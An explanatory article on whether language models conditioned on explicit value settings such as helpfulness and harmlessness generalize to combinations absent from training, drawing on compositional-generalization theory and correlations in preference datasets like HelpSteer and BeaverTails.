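# Generalization of value-conditioned language models to unseen combinations of value settings

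## What value conditioning is and what counts as an unseen combination

A value-conditioned language model takes a user's prompt and an explicit setting for each of several values, and answers accordingly. The values are usually helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but they can also be others, such as humour or toxicity. If each scale runs from 0 to 4, a security researcher might choose helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 1, while a children's homework site might choose helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 4. The same model can serve both without retraining. Each value that users can set separately is a *value dimension*, the position they choose on it is a *level*, and a set of levels, one for every dimension, is a *combination*.

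The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of value dimensions. With five levels each, two dimensions give 25 combinations, three give 125, and seven give 78,125. Training data cover only some of these, often unevenly, because values such as helpfulness and harmlessness tend to vary together in real answers. Users will eventually request a combination that was not in the training data, and developers want to know whether the model will then follow the requested settings or fall back on combinations it was trained on.

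### How a model receives its settings

The simplest method writes the settings into the model's input as text. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, placed a line like this one between the user's prompt and the answer:

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

Each score is a whole number from 0 to 9. In the training data, the scores describe an existing answer. When someone uses the trained model, they choose the scores and the model must write an answer that fits them. Seven dimensions with ten levels each give ten million possible combinations, and Dong and colleagues trained on fewer than 400,000 conversations, so most combinations must have been missing from the training data.

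The training step itself is often supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a language model that already writes fluently and trains it further on example answers so that it imitates them. The only change is that the settings join the input. For a prompt *x*, a combination *c* and an answer *y* that consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,c,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, c)$$

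where θ stands for the model's parameters and *D* for the dataset. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the prompt and the settings. It falls as the model assigns more probability to the tokens of an answer that really has those scores. Poor answers are useful here too, since a rude reply with a label that marks it as rude teaches the model what the low end of the scale means.

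The sum runs only over combinations in *D*. Two models could reach the same loss and still behave in opposite ways on a combination outside *D*, so a low loss alone doesn't show how a model will behave on unseen combinations. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, a survey by Gârbacea and Mei (2022), defines a condition as a testable statement about the input and a constraint as a testable statement about the output. In the loss above, the settings are a condition. The loss has no term for whether a finished answer shows harmlessness 1, so someone has to check that afterwards by generating answers and scoring them.

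A reward model, trained on human or AI judgements, usually scores the answers, here with one score per value. Reward models can also steer training. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers during training, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that score well. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better answer and lowering that of the other.

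*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adapted preference optimization to value settings by changing which answers count as better. If the user sets value *i* to level *c<sub>i</sub>*, an answer that scores *P<sub>i</sub>* on that value earns −|*P<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*|, up to a weighting factor. If the user leaves the value unset, the answer earns *P<sub>i</sub>*. So when a user asks for helpfulness 2, an answer that scores 2 is preferred to one that scores 5, other things equal.

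Conditioning language models on chosen attributes predates chat assistants. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, conditioned a network on six properties of film-review sentences at once, including sentiment, length and theme. They withheld one combination from training to see whether the network could still produce it, and it mostly could. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a larger model, with 1.63 billion parameters, on text preceded by a control code, a short label such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. Users could then supply and combine codes themselves. For example, Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a product. Keskar and colleagues also tried a combination that the training data lacked, the code for a politics forum with a prompt in French, and got a political post in French.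 They printed only one example of this and reported no measurement.

### Target scores and preference weights

A *target score* is how much of a value the answer should show. A *preference weight* is how much a value matters relative to the others, and the weights sum to 1. The SteerLM line above uses target scores. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use weights, which they state in ordinary words before the user's question, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They then train by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the reward-model scores, here 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score. When a user asks for animals to hunt for fun, their model lists deer, ducks and bears if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice on licences and local law at an even split, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness.

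Weights and target scores are easy to confuse. A weight of 0 on harmlessness means that the user does not care about harm, whereas a target score of 0 means that the user wants a harmful answer. Weights also give the user much less choice. With two values, the weight on one determines the weight on the other, and the user cannot request an answer that is poor on both.

In the ideal case, weights select a point on the *Pareto front*, the set of results where raising the score on one value requires lowering the score on another. Target scores can specify any point on the grid, including points below the front, where a deliberately dull answer would lie, and points beyond it, which the model cannot reach.

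Some systems convert users' weights into target scores. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reads target scores, and they used a formula to calculate those scores from the weights users state. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become the maximum score on the first value and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second. The formula always sets at least one value to its maximum score, so most combinations of target scores never occur in use.

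### Which combinations count as unseen

Suppose a developer has training answers with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 0 to 4. Reward models can produce such scores from human judgements like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), where people judged the two values separately. In the invented grid below, a dot marks each combination for which the developer has answers.

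| | Helpfulness 0 | Helpfulness 1 | Helpfulness 2 | Helpfulness 3 | Helpfulness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness 4** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Harmlessness 3** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Harmlessness 2** | ● | ● | ● | ● | – |
| **Harmlessness 1** | ● | ● | ● | – | – |
| **Harmlessness 0** | ● | ● | – | – | – |

An *unseen combination* is a combination of value levels that is absent from training, although each level occurs there in other combinations. In these data, for example, helpfulness 4 occurs with harmlessness 3 and 4, and harmlessness 0 occurs with helpfulness 0 and 1, but helpfulness 4 never occurs with harmlessness 0.

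Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) state the same idea formally in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. They split all attribute combinations into non-overlapping training and test sets, and require every individual attribute in the test set to appear somewhere in the training set. In their example, a model trains on (positive, male) and (negative, female) texts and then has to write a (negative, male) one.

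The grid's six unseen cells are probably not equally hard. Helpfulness 3 with harmlessness 1 has filled cells directly above it and to its left, while helpfulness 4 with harmlessness 0 has no filled neighbour, even diagonally. A test that withholds one cell from the middle of a full grid is therefore much easier for a model than one that withholds a corner.

Preference weights differ from grid levels. A model trained at helpfulness weights of 0.6 and 0.8 may be asked for 0.7. With only two values, the weight on helpfulness determines the weight on harmlessness, so the request falls between two trained points on a line and doesn't recombine separately trained settings. Success there is weak evidence about the combination missing from the grid. A level beyond the trained range, such as helpfulness 6 in the grid example, requires extrapolation, which is a separate problem.

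Some people could have good reason to request the combination in the empty corner at the bottom right. Guo and colleagues gave their model the prompt "What are some techniques for hiding money from law enforcement agencies?" A very helpful, not harmless answer lists offshore accounts, shell companies and cryptocurrencies, and their model wrote roughly that with helpfulness and honesty at 5 and harmlessness unset. A trainee fraud investigator could want this answer, as could a developer who needs harmful samples to test a filter. A very harmless, not helpful answer is a one-line refusal, which would suit an operator who would rather lose a customer than run a legal risk. When Guo and colleagues set harmlessness to 5 as well, the model discouraged the crime and suggested legal ways of protecting wealth. Their grader, GPT-4, counted that answer as helpful too, though the person who asked might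 not find it helpful.

Training data can easily include one of these answers and lack the other. Any safety-trained assistant produces refusals in bulk but declines to write detailed harmful answers, so those are harder to get. Guo and colleagues found no safety-related data in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they used, and built their own set of 3,000 harmful instructions, each with four answers from models of differing safety. Other datasets have different gaps. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) reports a negative correlation between reward-model scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Where that holds, answers that score high on both values or low on both are likely to be rare.

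### What sensible behaviour means

A model behaves sensibly on an unseen combination if it expresses each value at close to the level set, expresses values whose settings did not change as it did before, still writes good text, and fails in an acceptable way when the request is impossible. Each of these can be tested, though the last takes some judgement.

For closeness to the setting and for side effects, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, offer usable measures. They study rewriting, and treat each text as a point in a space whose axes are qualities such as formality and length, scaled from 0 to 1. *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the point the user asked for and the point the model reached. They split this error into two parts:

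- *Miscalibration* is the error along the direction of the requested change, divided by the size of that change.
- *Orthogonality* is the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the size of the change that actually took place. It captures side effects.

Suppose a text has formality 0.2 and length 0.5, and the user wants formality 0.6 at the same length. The model returns a text with formality 0.5 and length 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Both scores rose by 0.3, a total distance of about 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. Most of the steering error comes from the extra length, since formality missed its target by only 0.1.

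A value-conditioned model usually writes from scratch, so it has no source text to start from. The natural substitute is the model's own answer to the same prompt before the user changed one setting. Chang and colleagues also point out that ordinary chat logs make a poor test set for this purpose because they contain many requests such as "more formal and longer" but few such as "more formal but shorter", so they sample goals evenly instead.

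Text quality needs to be measured separately, because an answer can match every setting and still be unreadable. Zhong and colleagues report control accuracy, which is how often the text shows the requested attributes, separately from perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under another language model. They use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency. An assistant's answer should also address the question.

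These measures don't cover impossible requests. Chang and colleagues assume that every goal is feasible, but a full grid of values includes combinations that some prompts make impossible. Working bomb instructions can't score 4 on harmlessness, and a correct answer about the capital of Australia can't do much harm, whatever the user sets. A modest standard would require the model either to decline in plain words or to come as close to the request as it can, with any miss on the safe side. Gibberish or a response that fits some unrelated combination would fail. A tester can check closeness by generating answers to the same prompt under every combination covered in training, scoring them all, and seeing whether any is closer to the requested point than the model's original answer.

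## When theory says unseen combinations can be predicted

The smallest possible grid has two values, here helpfulness and harmlessness, at two levels each. A developer has training answers for three of the four combinations and wants to know what answers for the fourth should look like. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *f* be the average answer length in sentences. The numbers in this example are invented.

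| | Helpfulness low | Helpfulness high |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness low** | 2 | 5 |
| **Harmlessness high** | 4 | ? |

Raising helpfulness adds three sentences of detail, and raising harmlessness adds two sentences of warnings. Effects are *additive* if each setting changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the other setting is. In that case the missing cell follows from the other three (helpfulness comes first in the brackets):

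$$f(\text{high},\text{high}) = f(\text{high},\text{low}) + f(\text{low},\text{high}) - f(\text{low},\text{low}) = 5 + 4 - 2 = 7$$

If the prompt asks for something dangerous, though, high harmlessness should make the model drop the detail, so the answer stays at four sentences. The difference between the true 4 and the predicted 7 is an *interaction* of −3, meaning that the effect of helpfulness depends on the level of harmlessness. The three seen cells can't reveal this interaction, since they would be 2, 5 and 4 with or without it. Additivity also depends on the unit. If high helpfulness multiplies length by 2.5 instead of adding three sentences, the prediction from the same three cells is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

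Prediction is harder if the developer has only the low-low and high-high cells, with average lengths of, say, 2 and 7 sentences. The two effects add five sentences in total, but the helpfulness effect could be three, five or ten, with a harmlessness effect of two, zero or minus five. The predicted length at high helpfulness and low harmlessness would then be 5, 7 or 12 sentences, respectively. More answers from the same two cells would make the averages more precise but would not determine the split.

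### Which seen combinations are enough

An additive model of *d* values with *k* levels each needs one baseline and *k* − 1 steps per value, or *d*(*k* − 1) + 1 numbers in total. With five values at five levels each, that is 21 numbers for a grid of 3,125 cells. If additivity holds, a very small part of the grid can determine the rest.

If the effects add, 9 numbers determine the whole five-by-five grid in the previous section, which has 19 filled cells. Under additivity, its empty corner, helpfulness 4 with harmlessness 0, equals *f*(4,3) + *f*(0,0) − *f*(0,3), and all three of those cells are filled, so the corner is predictable too. Anyone who suspects the corner is especially hard to predict is mostly doubting that the effects still add there. Because the grid has more filled cells than additivity requires, the developer can partly test additivity by predicting each filled cell from the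 others and measuring the error. This test would miss an interaction that begins only in the corner.

Counting cells isn't enough, because the seen cells must also connect the levels. In the next grid all eight levels occur, and there are eight filled cells for seven unknown numbers:

| | Helpfulness 0 | Helpfulness 1 | Helpfulness 2 | Helpfulness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness 3** | ● | ● | – | – |
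| **Harmlessness 2** | ● | ● | – | – |
| **Harmlessness 1** | – | – | ● | ● |
| **Harmlessness 0** | – | – | ● | ● |

Adding 10 to the effects of helpfulness 2 and 3 and subtracting 10 from the effects of harmlessness 0 and 1 leaves every filled cell unchanged, but raises the prediction for helpfulness 3 with harmlessness 3 by 10. Both versions fit the data equally well. Filling any one of the empty cells would determine the predictions for all the others.

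*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition under which additivity determines unseen combinations. For two values, two seen cells are linked if they share a row or a column. If these links connect all the seen cells into one group, and every level of each value appears in at least one seen cell, additivity determines the full grid. If the seen cells form separate groups, additivity determines only the cells where a row and a column from the same group cross.

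For any number of values, they define a *discrete affine hull*. Each combination becomes a string of zeros and ones that marks the chosen level of each value. A new combination lies in the hull if its string is a weighted sum of seen strings, with weights that sum to 1. The weights can be negative. In the two-by-two grid, they are +1, +1 and −1.

Mahajan and colleagues also bound how many combinations a developer must collect when each is drawn uniformly at random from all possible combinations. For five values with five levels each, the bound is about 76 draws on average. For *d* values with *k* levels each, it grows only slightly faster than *d* × *k*, while the number of possible combinations grows as *k* to the power *d*. But training data for assistants are not drawn uniformly, and when values are correlated, new examples mostly repeat combinations already in the data.

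### The correct distribution of answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so a theory has to specify a whole distribution for the unseen combination. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* an answer, *a* the requested helpfulness label and *b* the requested harmlessness label. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,a,b)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\;p(a,b\mid x,y)}{p(a,b\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it only rescales the result. If *a* and *b* are independent given the prompt and the answer, the second factor on top splits in two:

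$$p(y\mid x,a,b)\;\propto\; p(y\mid x)\;p(a\mid x,y)\;p(b\mid x,y)$$

A developer can estimate *p*(*a* | *x*, *y*) and *p*(*b* | *x*, *y*) from separate data, without any examples that have both labels. SteerLM 2.0 trains a model towards a target of this form.

The independence condition only requires the scores to be independent for any given answer, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be strongly correlated across answers. If each score is a fixed function of the text, as with most reward models, the condition holds automatically. It fails when, for example, a human rater who dislikes an answer marks it down on both scales, because one label then carries information about the other that the text doesn't.

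Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for each value. Mahajan and colleagues call a distribution of this form an additive energy distribution. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-by-two grid, with log-probabilities in place of sentence counts. They prove that if the true and learned distributions both have this form and agree on every seen combination, they also agree on every combination in the hull. They also construct models that fit the seen combinations perfectly but are wrong outside the hull.

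The target can be correct but of little use when almost no answer has both properties. Suppose both values are set to the maximum, someone asks how to hide money from the police, and the possible answers fall into three types. The probabilities are again invented.

| Type of answer | Probability before conditioning | Chance of top helpfulness label | Chance of top harmlessness label | Probability after conditioning |
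|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for hiding money | 0.300 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 18% |
| Refusal | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 45% |
| Legal ways to protect wealth | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 37% |

Only the legal advice is likely to get both labels, yet most of the probability goes to answers that fail one of the two requests. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the classifiers' estimates. If the helpfulness classifier gives refusals a 0.01 probability of being helpful instead of 0.001, their share rises from 45% to 89%. If no answer can have both labels, *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*) is zero and the target is undefined.

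Ordinary training may miss the target even where it is well defined. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on coloured handwritten digits. They used classifiers to check whether each generated image had the requested digit and colour. When the training data included every pairing, in equal or unequal proportions, 99.98% of the images did. When it included only some pairings, 33.14% did, averaged over seen and unseen pairings.

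They also generated images by multiplying separate distributions for digit and colour, as in the formula above. This worked 98.15% of the time when all digit-colour pairs were equally common in training, 86.10% when some were more common than others and 7.40% when some were missing. Digit and colour are independent in reality, so the product should have worked as well as asking for the pair directly. Gaudi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to likelihood training, which reproduces any dependence in the training set. Value-conditioned language models often train on a likelihood loss too, so they probably have the same fault, though an image experiment can't show how large it would be.

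### Values that nearly always move together

Reward models face a similar problem, and value-conditioned models depend on their scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat reward modelling as a question of causal inference: which of two answers would a person prefer if the answers had been different? Besides the routine assumption that the recorded choice is the person's real choice, they need three conditions:

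- *Unconfoundedness*: no hidden factor affects both which texts a person judges and how that person judges them. In their example it fails because medical experts ask technical questions and also like technical answers.
- *Latent sufficiency*: a set of features of the prompt and answer, such as truthfulness or conciseness, captures everything in the text that affects the judgement.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has a probability above 0 and below 1.

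Their Proposition 2 then equates the expected preference between two new answers with the average recorded preference between answers that have the same features. So a reward model can score a new text if the data contain other texts with the same features. The proposition doesn't cover missing combinations of features, because it assumes positivity, which rules them out. To predict preferences for a missing combination, a developer still needs additivity or some substitute for it.

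Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two examples of data where positivity is weak. First, complete answers are usually long, so answers that are both complete and concise are rare. Second, people who rate for helpfulness tend to write ordinary requests, while people who rate for harmlessness write prompts meant to provoke harm, so the data contain little evidence of how a helpfulness rater would judge an answer to a harmful prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since data from several different environments can sometimes make up for a gap.

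A rare combination and an absent one call for different remedies. Suppose a developer fits a linear regression with two values as predictors. The variance of the estimated effect of the first value is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_1)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_1^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* the number of examples, *s*₁² the variance of the first value's levels and *r* the correlation between the two values. With uncorrelated values the last factor is 1. At *r* = 0.63, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report for truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, it is about 1.7. At *r* = 0.943 it is about 9, so the developer needs nine times as many examples for the same precision. That is expensive but possible. At *r* = 1 the factor is infinite, and no amount of data from the same source will separate the effects.

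Examples with one value high and the other low help separate the two values' effects. With two equally common levels per value, such examples make up 1,850 of every 10,000 at a correlation of 0.63 and 285 at a correlation of 0.943.

A low correlation doesn't mean that the grid is full, though. If every filled cell in the previous section's five-by-five grid holds the same number of answers, the correlation is only 0.38 and the variance factor 1.17, even though six cells are empty. Estimating the two separate effects therefore takes little extra data. But the factor describes only how precisely a developer can measure additive effects, so a low value doesn't rule out an interaction in a cell without data.

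### What networks do with an unseen pair

Some models can only add on an unseen pair, whether or not the true effects add. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved this for kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, and which approximate some neural networks. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share. For a pair seen in training, the output is then

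$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model fit any interaction in the training data. An unseen pair has no such term, so the model would predict 7 sentences in the opening example even if the truth is 4. With three values, a model that saw high helpfulness together with high harmlessness at one level of honesty can reuse their interaction at another level.

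Lippl and Stachenfeld also found two ways models can fail on tasks where adding is enough. One is a *memorization leak*, in which the model stores part of what it learned in the pair term. That part is missing for new pairs, so the model's predictions shrink towards the average. In one example with a single row and a single column of training cells, their formula puts the predictions at two-thirds of the correct values. The shrinkage decreases as training covers more rows and columns. A value-conditioned model with this fault would respond too mildly to an extreme unseen request.

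The other failure is *shortcut bias*, where the model relies on one component because that component predicts most of the training outcomes. In a task where one component alone could predict two-thirds of the training data, image networks did worse than chance on the withheld combinations. Correlated value settings can lead to the same shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their theory on three types of image network and left large language models to future work.

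A network's internal representations may also be additive, meaning that each level has its own vector and a combination is represented by the sum of its levels' vectors. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that two seen combinations per level are then enough for a classifier to recognise all the others. The connection condition still applies, since the four-by-four grid above has two combinations per level but leaves the effects unresolved.

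In their experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way needed far more coverage than additivity requires in principle. They trained image classifiers on properties such as shape and colour, with three levels for each. When each level appeared in only one combination, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen combinations, even with four times as many images. This is expected, because the two properties were perfectly correlated. But when training covered six of the nine combinations, which do connect all the levels, digit recognition still fell by about 78% on the rest. On larger grids, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% for most datasets only when training covered more than about three-quarters of the grid.

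The same group later proved a converse in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026). It concerns models that turn an image into a vector, from which a linear classifier reads off each property. Suppose the classifier succeeds on every combination after training on a small set, and makes the same predictions whichever valid set it is trained on. For properties with two levels, each image's vector must then be a sum of parts, one per property, and changing different properties must move the vector in directions at right angles to each other. One valid kind of training set has a baseline combination plus, for each property, a combination that changes only that property. A developer could collect data on value settings the same way. Uselis and colleagues found that large image models only partly have this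 structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

Other recent theorems allow some interactions. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) lets each hidden part of the output depend on several inputs, as long as those inputs occurred together somewhere in training. For example, a model can depict a peacock eating rice if it has learned from a chicken what eating rice looks like. The fewer inputs each part depends on, the easier this condition is to meet. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proves a related result for image generators, and gets a failing model to generalize by forcing each part of the image to depend on only a few pixels and conditions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies similar ideas to language-model reasoning, and lets the set of target combinations exclude incompatible ones.

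These results would help most with a model that has many values, where most pairs probably don't interact. If humour doesn't affect how harmlessness works, the training data needn't include every level of humour with every level of harmlessness. The results help much less with helpfulness and harmlessness. The amount of dangerous detail in an answer depends on both, so the training data would have to include the two levels together, and that combination is the one that is missing.

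### How well the assumptions fit values

Additivity is the most doubtful assumption, because the cells are not empty by chance. Refusals keep very helpful, very harmful answers out of the data, and those refusals are an interaction between the two settings. The effects of helpfulness and harmfulness may well add on a harmless factual question, but they probably don't on a question about explosives, where the empty cell matters most. The effects can also change with the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

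Mahajan and colleagues' theorem also requires the learned model to have the additive form. A language model that reads its settings as text has no such constraint. Mahajan and colleagues built the constraint into classifiers and tested them on data with one group of examples withheld at a time. One dataset, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the worst group was 7.5% with ordinary training and 58.7% with their method. With no group withheld, it was 68.0% with ordinary training and 74.7% with their method. The constraint therefore recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by withholding a group. They leave text and image generators for later work.

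They also assume that every possible output has a nonzero probability under every combination. Language models meet this condition in principle, since they give every string of tokens some probability, however tiny. But the theorem also requires those probabilities to be exactly right on the seen combinations, and training data provide very little information about the probabilities of answers that almost never occur.

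Coarse or missing labels may also cause problems. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that rounding the conditions, or leaving some out, worsens generalization to new combinations. The paper calls the link to existing theorems suggestive, because the theorems don't model rounded or missing conditions. Value-conditioned models often round values or omit them. SteerLM rounds its scores to whole numbers, and Guo and colleagues let users leave values unset.

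Much of this theory also describes supervised training in small, controlled settings, but developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier analyses and cites a result that coverage alone is not always sufficient. Most of the theorems also treat a combination as either present or absent. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures coverage on a continuous scale, from uniform sampling to complete absence. Its experiments test new combinations of tasks, but a graded measure would also suit value data, where one combination may have three examples and another thirty thousand.

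## Which value combinations training data contain

The best-documented correlations come from two Nvidia datasets for training SteerLM-style models. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. People scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and 37,120 answers passed the quality checks. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same scoring for 21,362 answers from several models and some human writers. The table shows how strongly each quality correlates with helpfulness, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

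| | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Average score, HelpSteer | Average score, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

In HelpSteer2, ratings for correctness and helpfulness are very strongly correlated. A developer could offer users a separate setting for each, but the dataset contains few answers in which the two differ much. Verbosity is nearly uncorrelated with helpfulness, so those two should be much easier to separate using this data.

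The HelpSteer paper also reports correlations for Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers, in which the closest score to helpfulness is quality. Quality correlates with creativity at 0.34 and with humour at −0.10. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

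None of these figures involves harmlessness, which crowdworkers judged separately from helpfulness in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for each value. They made 333,963 safety judgements on 99,734 distinct answers, and 44.64% of the judgements were "safe".

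Because helpfulness has only a ranking, the data can't place an answer at helpfulness 4, only above or below another answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted how often the two rankings conflict. In 53.83% of pairs, the more helpful answer was the less harmless one. Each pair supplies two answers, so this figure fixes the share of answers in each combination:

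| | Less helpful of the two | More helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| **More harmless of the two** | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| **Less harmless of the two** | 23.1% | 26.9% |

The four cells are almost equal in size, and the correlation is only −0.08. By comparison, Li and colleagues found a conflict among three values in 11.86% of pairs in HelpSteer, and among all five in 17.94%.

The true conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is probably stronger than the table suggests, because random errors in the rankings push the share of conflicting pairs towards 50%. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, when guessing would give about 50%. If their errors were independent, a rough correction gives a correlation of about −0.33, with a conflict in two-thirds of pairs. Lee and colleagues found a stronger conflict when they used reward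 models to score a language model's own answers to BeaverTails prompts. Their helpfulness and harmlessness models ordered only 26% of pairs the same way, and the rank correlation was −0.66. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the crowdworkers ranked different answers.

Rankings also give little information about absolute levels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset with the same two rankings, includes a pair of answers to a request for help with hacking a government database. Both explain how to do it. Annotators ranked one as more helpful and the other as more harmless, but marked both as severely harmful.

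Pairs in which even the safer answer is harmful may be common. *PKU-SafeRLHF* marks the safer of two answers in each pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs, and it rated 82.2% of the safer answers unsafe. The filtering figures imply that both answers were unsafe in about the same share of pairs. If a developer treated every "more harmless" answer as an example of high harmlessness, most of the examples for that setting would therefore be harmful text.

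The opposite mistake is to count a pair of answers as a conflict when neither is harmful. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows two answers to someone who wants to build a phishing website. Both refuse, but one also offers legitimate guidance. That answer scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness, so the pair counts as a conflict.

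A grid of value combinations needs absolute scores for both values. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) provides part of such a grid for BeaverTails, where a classifier judged 19% of the harmless conversations unhelpful and the other 81% helpful. A developer might have expected few conversations to be both harmless and helpful, because the prompts were written to provoke harm.

### How much of the grid can be full

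SteerLM's training data contained fewer than 400,000 conversations, while there were ten million possible combinations of value settings. Even if every conversation had a different combination, at least 96% of the combinations were missing from the data.

The data can cover combinations of a few attributes much more densely than the full grid. Two ten-level attributes have 100 pairs of levels, so each pair had up to 4,000 conversations on average. The average falls to at most 400 per combination for three attributes, 40 for four and 4 for five. If most interactions involve only two attributes, as the theory in the previous section requires, the data could in principle be ample.

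HelpSteer2 has an average of about seven answers for each of its 3,125 possible combinations, but the answers are not spread evenly, because their correctness and helpfulness scores rarely differ by much. The published averages, standard deviations and correlation imply that the two scores are two or more levels apart in at most 5% of the answers, or about 1,000. Those answers have to cover 12 of the 25 possible pairs of correctness and helpfulness levels.

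### Why values move together

Some qualities are related in fact as well as in the ratings, since an answer with wrong facts seldom helps anyone. If a link is real, the correlation should persist when labelling improves. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, which had at least three. Wang and colleagues suggest that facts matter more to overall helpfulness once nearly every answer is coherent. The rise is only weak evidence of a real link, though, because the HelpSteer2 answers also vary more in helpfulness and correctness, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation by itself.

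Annotators may also let one judgement influence another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave one overall verdict (61.65%). However, two separate scores from the same person could still influence each other.

A better test would correlate one annotator's correctness scores with another's helpfulness scores for the same answers. If the correlation is clearly lower than when both scores come from the same annotator, the difference reflects that annotator's overall impression of the answer. The individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 would allow this comparison.

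Scoring rules can also tie values together. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a dataset that includes images, annotators are to ignore safety when they score helpfulness, but must give a bare refusal a score of 0, so no bare refusal can appear in a combination with helpfulness above 0. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines allow refusals to differ in helpfulness, ranking a refusal with an explanation and safety advice as more helpful than "Sorry, I can't help you."

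The choice of prompts also contributes to the correlation between values. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness are each labeled on only one kind of prompt. BeaverTails labels every pair for both values, but its prompts come from collections of attempts to provoke harm. Its table of combinations is therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions, where the two values probably conflict less. Computing the correlation separately for each kind of prompt would show how much of it comes from the mix of prompts.

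Merging datasets can make this worse, because the same label can mean different things in different datasets. GPT-4o-mini rated 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* explains that "rejected" there often means less helpful. A developer who read "rejected" as "harmful" would put thousands of safe answers at the bottom of the harmlessness scale.

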